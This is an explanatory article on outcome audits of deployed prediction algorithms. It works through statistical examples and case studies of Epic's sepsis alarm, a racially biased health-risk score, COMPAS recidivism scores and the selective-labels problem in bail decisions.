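# Finding faults in high-stakes algorithms when later outcomes cannot be checked

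## What is an outcome audit, and what does it need in order to work?

Hospitals, courts, lenders and public agencies use algorithms to make predictions about people, such as whether a patient will fall ill or a borrower will repay a loan. An outcome audit compares a system's past predictions or decisions with what later happened. The auditor collects the predictions, finds out what happened to the people concerned, and counts how often the system was wrong and in which direction. Auditors mark each prediction right or wrong by checking it against a record of what was actually true, which they call the ground truth.

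Writers on algorithms use "audit" for many kinds of evaluation, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out. That paper reserves the word for outside checks of compliance with a law or standard. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), computer scientists mostly mean a suite of tests on a system's inputs and outputs. Raji and Buolamwini's definition, quoted in *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, is closer to an outcome audit: "the collection and analysis of outcomes from a fixed algorithm". But those outcomes are the algorithm's own results, and an outcome audit also needs information about what later happened to people.

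Much of this work goes on under other names, such as external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or time its developer did not use. Academic statisticians and clinicians do most of it, often with no tie to the developer. They apply the model without refitting it and measure how accurate its predictions are, as Riley, Archer and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) describes an external validation of the Framingham score, a formula for heart-disease risk that the UK's health-guidance institute recommended at the time. Two outside statisticians, Collins and Altman, found that its predicted risks were systematically off and that using it at the treatment thresholds of the time brought no net benefit. Many models are never externally validated. Of the ten studies reviewed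 in *Prediction of frailty in community older adults based on machine learning* (2026), only three included an external validation.

Monitoring in use is the same comparison, repeated by whoever runs the system, such as a hospital, bank or vendor. A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts too many deaths because care has improved. Yet validation studies mostly test models in new places and seldom at later times. In the review that *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (2013) draws on, 18 of 21 external validations tested a model in another area and three tested it in the same area at a later time.

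Data journalists do outcome audits too. They obtain a system's scores through public-records requests, purchases or leaks, match them to court, medical or other records, and publish the results. Regulators can do the same, with the power to demand the data.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, a model estimates each patient's risk of developing a serious infection within two days. An alarm sounds for any patient whose estimated risk is 30% or more. Two days later, an auditor checks which patients developed a serious infection.

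| Risk the model assigned | Patients | Infected | Not infected | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of infected patients that the alarm catches, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out right, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. This alarm correctly classifies 820 of 1,000 patients, but a model that never sounded an alarm would correctly classify 900.

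Neither figure measures how well the model ranks patients overall, which statisticians call discrimination. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random infected patient has a higher score than a random uninfected one, with a tie counting half. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Each infected patient in the 40% row outscores 760 uninfected patients and ties with 140, which gives 760 + 70 = 830 points. Each one in the 10% row gets 625 points, and each one in the 2% row gets 245. The total is 71,000, and 71,000 / 90,000 is about 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5. Whether 0.79 is good depends on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might count as high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is harder.

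A model is calibrated when its predicted rates match the observed rates. Here the lower two rows match exactly, but in the top row the model predicted that 40% of patients would fall ill, and 30% did. Over the whole hospital it predicted 120 infections (80 + 30 + 10), and 100 occurred.

An algorithm can rank patients well and still fail to flag any of them. Suppose a software update halves every predicted risk, to 20%, 5% and 1%. No patient now reaches the 30% threshold, so the alarm never sounds and sensitivity is zero. The AUC is still 0.79 because the ranking is the same, so an auditor who reported only the AUC would miss the failure.

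Positive predictive value changes with the setting, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the original model is used at a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 fall ill, and it still catches 60% of them and wrongly flags the same share of healthy patients (140 in 900). It will raise 12 true alarms and about 152 false ones, so its positive predictive value drops to about 7%. This is a large part of why validators want data from more than one place, and why *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues against calling any model "externally valid" once and for all.

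In real validations, a good summary figure can hide a fault. Riley and colleagues took a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, based on data from 2,188 patients, and tested it on 38,642 others. The AUC was 0.81, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, almost perfect. Still, the model overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. Sorting patients into ten equal groups would have hidden most of this error, because nine of the ten groups were below that level. The three-row table above has the same weakness to a greater degree.

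### Five conditions

All of that arithmetic assumed that the "infected" column was there to fill in, and that it was correct. A check against outcomes works only under conditions that are easy to take for granted in a hospital:

1. Someone can observe the outcome. A laboratory can confirm an infection. Nobody can observe a risk, as Riley and colleagues point out; a patient either has the event or does not, so an auditor can check a "20%" only across many patients with similar scores. Where the thing that matters is hard to measure, auditors fall back on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it, such as cost in place of illness. The audit is then no better than the proxy.

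2. The outcome arrives soon enough to act on. The feedback delay is the time between a prediction and the moment its outcome is known. For death within 30 days it is a month. For the return of breast cancer within five years, another of Riley and colleagues' examples, it is five years, during which the model goes on influencing treatment, some patients drop out of sight, and the treatments themselves may change.

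3. Someone records the outcome independently of the system. PROBAST, a checklist for bias in prediction studies that Riley and colleagues recommend, includes the question of whether those who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. If doctors diagnose an infection partly because the alarm sounded, the alarm will look better than it is. The error can also run the other way: if doctors answer the alarm with early treatment and prevent the infection, a correct warning goes down in the record as a false one.

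4. The outcome goes on record whichever way the system decided. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, and learns nothing about the people it refused. Researchers call such partial records selective labels.

5. There are enough cases. What counts is the number of events, more than the number of people. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large real dataset to see how six published models fared at different sizes, and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. The invented hospital only just qualifies. With its 100 infections, the 60% sensitivity has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way; with ten infections the margin would be about thirty. Riley and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part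 3)*, warn that many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, and prefer a calculation for each model and setting to any rule of thumb.

These conditions can fail separately. A bank may have millions of loans on file and still not know whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Outside researchers could check the sepsis warning model sold by Epic, a US health-records company, because hospital records came close to meeting all the conditions.

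### Why quick, clear feedback matters

Psychologists studying when to trust a human expert's intuition reached similar requirements. Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, people get "timely and veridical feedback" on their judgments (Hogarth, 2002, *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*). In a wicked one, the feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in responses that are quite wrong.

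His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and he was always right because he carried the infection from one patient to the next on his hands. A naive outcome audit would have given him a perfect score. The feedback was quick, plentiful and unambiguous, but it was not independent of the person being tested.

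*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later broke wickedness down by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply the lesson. Its example is a personnel manager who hires by test score. If the firm never hires low scorers, the manager never finds out how they would have done. If the people it hires get excellent mentors, their good performance makes the test look better than it is. If the applicant pool changes unnoticed, past success becomes a weaker guide to the next candidate. More data of the same kind will not necessarily help, since the gap between the settings is systematic. The same applies to an auditor, so doing well on one of the five conditions does not make up for failing another. For example, a large number of cases does not make up for a one-sided record.

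*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) brought together Daniel Kahneman, who had documented errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They agreed that real skill requires an environment with regular, valid cues and an adequate chance to learn them through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Both requirements can hold for nurses, some of whom sense that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it, but not for people who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get good feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and they are more confident than their skill justifies. An expert's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the expert is right.

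As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and the training school sent back statistics on how they had done. The statistics showed that his assessments had next to no predictive value, but his sense of knowing each candidate did not weaken. Even when a record of outcomes reaches the right person, it may change nothing unless somebody is prepared to act on it. Kahneman and Klein hold that algorithms need continuous human monitoring for a similar reason, and they add that this monitoring is hard to sustain because operators become passive once a machine is in charge.

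Delayed outcomes hinder an auditor less than an expert. An expert has to learn case by case, so a long delay may prevent learning altogether, whereas an auditor can analyse ten years of old files in a week. Delay hurts an audit mainly because harm accumulates in the meantime and the system may have changed by the time the answer comes. The other conditions apply equally to both. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building a prediction algorithm include a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases, and checking an algorithm requires much the same. Developers and auditors therefore often use the same kind of record, and a flaw in it can mislead both.

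### Testing behaviour and reading internals

An outcome audit needs a system's predictions and the outcomes, but not access to the model's internals. These internals are the code, the weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network) and the activations (the values the network computes on a given input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able only to choose inputs and study outputs, and white-box access as also being able to examine the internals and retrain the model. Testing behaviour shows what a system did on the cases tested. Examining the internals might reveal a fault that none of those cases triggered, without waiting for an outcome, but auditors would still need to check the patient to find out whether a prediction came true.

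Researchers disagree about how much a model's internals matter. For medical models, PROGRESS 3 argues that performance in validation is "arguably all that matters" and that how a model was developed matters little if it performs well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. Casper and colleagues counter that AI systems accept too many possible inputs for anyone to understand the systems from outputs alone, and that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different systems in mind. The heart-attack model has eight predictors, and tens of thousands of patients cover the combinations that matter fairly well, but no dataset covers the inputs that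 matter for a language model that well.

This would be more than a dispute about method if people had found faults in deployed high-stakes algorithms only where they could compare predictions with later outcomes. Auditors would then have little besides a system's internals to examine when its faults leave no clear outcome. A single well-documented fault found without outcome records would refute this historical claim. A weaker claim, that outcome checks found most faults or found them sooner, could survive such a case. It would be harder to prove because the historical record, like the bank's loan book, is incomplete and includes only the faults that somebody found.

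## How did checks against later outcomes find faults in deployed algorithms?

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, so Epic built a sepsis warning into its patient-record software, which more than half of US hospitals use. The Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications, diagnoses and other entries, then converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using records from three health systems. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggests a score between five and eight.

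### The sepsis alarm at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis alarm at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of the data used to develop it. They reviewed past scores from 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of six, the alarm went off in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the hospitalisations with an alert, 12% involved sepsis.

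Doctors were already catching many of these cases, so the researchers also counted the patients the model flagged who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or 7% of the sepsis cases. The model raised about 38 alerts for each patient it might have helped.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported the company's claim that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to cast a wide net, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the same 183 patients. That second point is fair, and whether finding those patients justifies 6,971 alerts is for a hospital to judge. The point about the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but catches fewer cases,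 and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold also would not have changed the AUC of 0.63.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

Much of the gap between Michigan's figure and Epic's came from how sepsis cases were recorded. Doctors have no definitive test for sepsis, so anyone who checks a sepsis model has to decide which patients had it and what hour it began.

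Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the disagreement with Epic in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He attributed it to different definitions of the onset and timing of sepsis, not to errors in Epic's calculations. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In Singh's view, Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

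An earlier study had already found signs of the problem. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had one author who worked at Epic, tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. With diagnosis codes as the outcome, the model had an AUC of 0.73, better than the hospitals' existing early-warning score. But it typically reached its alert threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. The researchers suggested that some of the lag arose because the model did not yet run in the emergency departments.

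The choice of sepsis definition alone can change how accurate a model appears. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The definitions gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 sepsis cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The difference of 0.09 between the lowest and highest AUC is large enough to change the verdict on a borderline model.

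At Michigan, timing made a much bigger difference. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They kept a single definition throughout and varied only which of the model's scores were eligible, using each patient's highest eligible score.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
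| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the formal criteria. The model counted antibiotics among its inputs, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that information about the answer gets into the data used to predict it. The leakage made the model look more accurate than it was.

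Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Predicting sepsis before a doctor suspects it is hard for any model because the record contains less information early in a stay. To gauge that effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and relied mainly on vital signs and basic patient information. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, so it no longer outperformed the simple model.

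By the five conditions, a sepsis alarm should be easy to check. Outcomes come within hours or days, the hospital follows patients whether or not the alarm sounds, and Michigan's 2,552 cases were more than ten times the 200 events that Collins and colleagues recommend. But experts define sepsis differently, and the outcome record was not independent of the data the model used. An auditor who ignored the order of events would have reported 0.87. The researchers could avoid this error because the hospital recorded the time of every order and score.

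### Other hospitals and a second version

A single hospital's result could be specific to that hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a comparison of nine US hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients.

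Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with many small decision trees, and hospitals can now retrain it on their own records. Its target is Sepsis-3, which defines sepsis as suspected infection with worsening organ function. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the new version had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. On this evidence, Epic had largely repaired the fault that Kamran and colleagues found.

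The alarm still flags mostly patients without sepsis. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Following Epic's guidance, the researchers also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

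The recorded outcome may also still depend on the algorithm's alerts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as infected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Untreated cases are therefore missing from the record, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version. This is somewhat reassuring, although all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts.

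*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), raised a different objection, that most validations give each patient one score, usually the highest. At Tufts, a system of three hospitals around Boston, this method gave an AUC of 0.86. It used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. But a nurse has to interpret each score as it appears. When the team checked whether sepsis followed each hourly score within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Other teams that evaluated individual predictions reported higher AUCs. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Tufts used the model without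 local retraining, which may account for part of the difference.

None of these figures measures whether patients do better. Epic argues that patients do benefit. In Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director cited a trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland that ended early because a team-based response to the alerts was working so well, and customers' reports of a 20.6% reduction in deaths from sepsis. A mediocre predictor can still help if it makes a team look at patients sooner. But customers' reports are weak evidence because satisfied customers are the most likely to send them, and the MetroHealth trial tested the combined effect of the alert and the new way of working.

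### A score that predicted the wrong thing well

The sepsis model failed on the outcome it was supposed to predict. A commercial score for managing patients' health did well on its own outcome, and its fault appeared only when researchers checked the score against a different outcome.

US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They cannot enrol everyone, so they buy software that ranks patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product using a large academic hospital's records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The records included each patient's score and later costs, diagnoses and test results.

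The score was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and Black and White patients with the same score did go on to cost about the same. An outcome audit that checked only cost would have found no fault. When the researchers compared patients' health, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness such as high blood pressure and poorly managed diabetes. Among patients at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

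The algorithm had used cost as a proxy for illness, but cost understated how ill Black patients were. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. The researchers put the gap at about $1,800 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce that gap, even without information about race.

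The bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the score selected, but would have made up 46.5% if the software had treated equally sick patients equally.

This was still an outcome audit, but the choice of outcome depended on a judgement that the programme existed to help patients who were sick rather than those whose care was expensive. A hospital that wanted only to hold down spending could have defended the original score, and statistics alone would not have settled the argument.

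The case seems to meet the other conditions well. The outcomes arrived within a year, the hospital recorded costs and diagnoses for patients inside and outside the programme, and the researchers had data on tens of thousands of patients. The main gap in the record probably made the fault look smaller than it was. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, so if Black patients saw doctors less often, some of their illnesses would be missing from the record, and the true difference in health would be larger than the researchers measured.

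The developer could have run the same comparison. When the researchers approached the company, it repeated the analysis on its national data, covering more than 3.6 million patients, and found the same bias. A trial version of the algorithm that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

Courts in many US states use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS, sold by a company formerly called Northpointe, rates each defendant from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and keeps the calculation secret.

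*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, checked COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

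To define reoffending, the reporters used the score's stated purpose. According to Northpointe's own guide, it predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so they counted new arrests in that period and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. For the comparison by race, they used 7,214 people with enough follow-up and counted a medium or high score as a warning.

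| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Warned about, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those warned about | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Coverage focused on the second and third rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated higher risk, and White defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score.

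ProPublica reported that Northpointe disputed the analysis and based its main defence on the bottom row. In both groups, roughly six in ten of the people who got a warning were rearrested, so a warning meant about the same for each. Judges have good reason to want this coarse form of calibration. If a 7 meant different levels of risk for Black and White defendants, a judge would have to consider race to interpret the score.

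Both sides were describing the same table correctly. The arithmetic does not allow a score to satisfy both standards when the groups have different rearrest rates, unless it makes no false warnings at all. To see why, take a group in which a share *p* is rearrested. Let FPR be the share of the others who get a warning, FNR the share of the rearrested who do not, and PPV the share of warnings that prove right. The correct warnings are *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group, and the false ones are (1 − *p*) × FPR. Dividing the first by the second gives

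PPV / (1 − PPV) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − FNR) / FPR]

If two groups have the same PPV, the left side is the same for both. If their rearrest rates differ, *p* / (1 − *p*) differs, so the last bracket must differ too, which means at least one of their error rates must differ. In Broward County, *p* / (1 − *p*) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. The last bracket was 1.61 and 2.23 respectively, so the two products were fairly close, at 1.70 and 1.45.

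If COMPAS had made errors at the same rates for Black defendants as it did for White defendants, about 70% of the Black defendants with a warning would have been rearrested, compared with 59% of the White ones. The same label would then have understated the risk of Black defendants relative to White defendants. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof along these lines soon after ProPublica's story. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels: a score calibrated within each group cannot also give both groups' reoffenders the same average score and both groups' non-reoffenders the same average score, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

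ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the score had wrongly rated Black people as higher risk much more often than white people. Whether that counts as a defect in the software depends on which standard a court ought to meet, which outcome data cannot settle. Other results in the same analysis are harder to defend by any standard. Only 20% of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime were arrested for one. Among people rated high risk, 61% of the men and 48% of the women reoffended within two years, so the score overstated women's risk by the standard Northpointe relied on. The company sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

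COMPAS meets the conditions for an outcome audit less well than the hospital systems do. Rearrest is a proxy for crime, and police miss many offences. If they watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will arrest more Black people for the same behaviour. Part of the gap between 51% and 39% may therefore reflect policing, but how much cannot be determined from arrest records. This also weakens Northpointe's defence, because warnings that are equally accurate for both groups when checked against arrests may not be equally accurate about crimes. The records are also incomplete for defendants kept in jail, who had little chance to be rearrested.

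Having to wait for outcomes also led to a mistake in ProPublica's analysis. A two-year follow-up works only if the analyst applies the cut-off to everyone. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not been rearrested, but kept them if they had. This left too many reoffenders in the data and put the overall rearrest rate at 45%, which Barenstein corrected to 36%. The correction also lowers the share of warnings that prove right, so the 63% and 59% in the table are too high. ProPublica's headline finding still holds because the correction hardly changes the two error rates, each of which is calculated only among people who were rearrested or only among those who were not.

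ProPublica also made a claim about the formula. Using a regression that controlled for earlier crimes, age, sex and later rearrest, its reporters calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White ones to get a medium or high score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, tried to reconstruct parts of the secret formula from public data and reached conclusions that conflict with some of ProPublica's claims about it. The reconstruction also suggested that many COMPAS scores may be miscomputed. Checking scores against later outcomes is a good way to learn how often they are wrong and about whom, but it reveals little about how they are calculated.

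### How long the records waited

The feedback delay in these systems ranged from hours to two years. Most of the wait to find the faults came after this delay, when the outcomes were on file but nobody had compared them with the algorithms' outputs. This second wait can be called the audit delay.

| System | Outcome known after | In use by | Fault published | Who held the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
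| Epic Sepsis Model | Hours or days | 2017 | June 2021 | Each hospital held both scores and outcomes |
| Health-risk score | About a year | 2013 | October 2019 | The hospital; the developer had national data |
| COMPAS in Broward County | Two years | 2010 | May 2016 | The sheriff held the scores; the county clerk published the criminal records |

The sepsis alarm had the shortest feedback delay, yet it ran for about four years before an independent team reported its weakness. The scores were already in the hospital's files, so researchers in the later Michigan study "only had to pull the data", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Any hospital using the model could have done the same. Wong and colleagues noted in 2026 that hospitals commonly switch on such tools without checking them locally.

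Northpointe's own validation of COMPAS, published in 2009, compared how well the score ranked defendants of each race and found little difference, 69% for White defendants and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica's figures on that measure were also nearly equal. Neither comparison could reveal that the errors fell in opposite directions for the two groups. A simple table of errors by race could, and Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had already used one in 2006 to check a rival score on 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that it wrongly rated 43% of the African American men as high risk, against 28% of the White men. When Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 risk tools in 2013, most had only one or two US validation studies, often by the people who had built the tool.

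ProPublica worked quickly once it had the records, publishing on 23 May 2016 after its follow-up ended on 1 April. It had chosen Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. In a state with weaker laws, the same score could have made the same errors without reporters being able to count them. The health-risk score was harder for outsiders to examine because medical records are private and the patients whom the programme passed over could not compare their scores with anyone else's.

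Epic released the next version of its sepsis model in November 2022, more than a year after the Michigan study had made national news. A validation in emergency departments came out in 2025, and the first to cover several health systems appeared in February 2026. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

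## When do recorded outcomes hide a fault?

The faults in Epic's sepsis alarm, the health-risk score and COMPAS became visible once somebody matched scores to outcomes. But an auditor can match thousands of cases promptly and carefully and still pass a faulty system, because decisions people make after the prediction can change the outcome. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody can learn how that person would have behaved if released. If a doctor treats a patient aggressively, a likely death may become a recovery. The record is correct about what happened, but the auditor needs to know what would have happened under a different decision, which statisticians call a counterfactual outcome.

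### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether the person will return to court and stay out of trouble. The court can check that prediction only for the people it releases. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and proposed a way around it.

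A hypothetical court has 1,000 defendants, of whom 600 have a stable home and 400 do not. The judge learns who has a stable home by talking to them, but the court's files do not record it. If the judge released everyone, 10% of those with a stable home and 50% of the others would fail, meaning they would miss a court date or face a new arrest. The judge releases 500 of the people with a stable home and 100 of the others.

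| | Defendants | Would fail if released | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 600 | 100 | 17% |
| Detained | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |

In a real court, the middle and bottom rows would be blank. A score trained on the court's records would put the average risk at 17%, and an audit against the same records would find the score well calibrated. If the court then relied on the score to release more people, the failure rate would be well above the forecast. The auditor could be certain only that the rate for everyone lies between 10%, if none of the detained would have failed, and 50%, if all of them would have.

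Outcomes can be missing for one kind of disagreement between a model and a human but not for the other. D'Amour (2025) gives an example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. As a student, he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the model would have refused a borrower whom a loan officer had approved, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. When the model would have approved someone the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no record. The company could therefore test whether a stricter model made sense, but it had little evidence on whether to lend to more people.

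A common correction for unrepresentative data is to give extra weight to the released defendants who most resemble the detained ones. This works only if the files contain all the information the judge acted on, and in the hypothetical court they do not. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the files are complete. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, the record contains no similar released defendants to weight more heavily. They suggest drawing on the cases where experts consistently agree, for instance by assuming that a person whom every judge would detain would have failed. That is reasonable for building a model, but it is awkward for an audit, whose purpose may be to find out whether the judges are all making the same mistake.

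### What lenient judges reveal

The remedy of Lakkaraju and colleagues, called contraction, relies on the fact that some judges release far more people than others. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that a more lenient judge in the same court also hears 1,000 cases, and releases 900 people, of whom 218 fail. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, the auditor would do the following:

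1. Take the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's score and strike off the 300 with the highest risk, which leaves 600, the number the strict judge released.
3. Count the failures among those 600 and divide by all 1,000 defendants.

If 90 of the remaining 600 had failed, the algorithm's failure rate would be 9%, compared with 10% for the strict judge at the same release rate. The auditor does not have to guess any outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and reports that researchers used it on bail data to show that algorithms can outperform some judges.

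Contraction cannot test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also leaves out the 100 people that judge detained. If the algorithm would have released some of them, the auditor has tested it on a slightly easier group than it would face in use.

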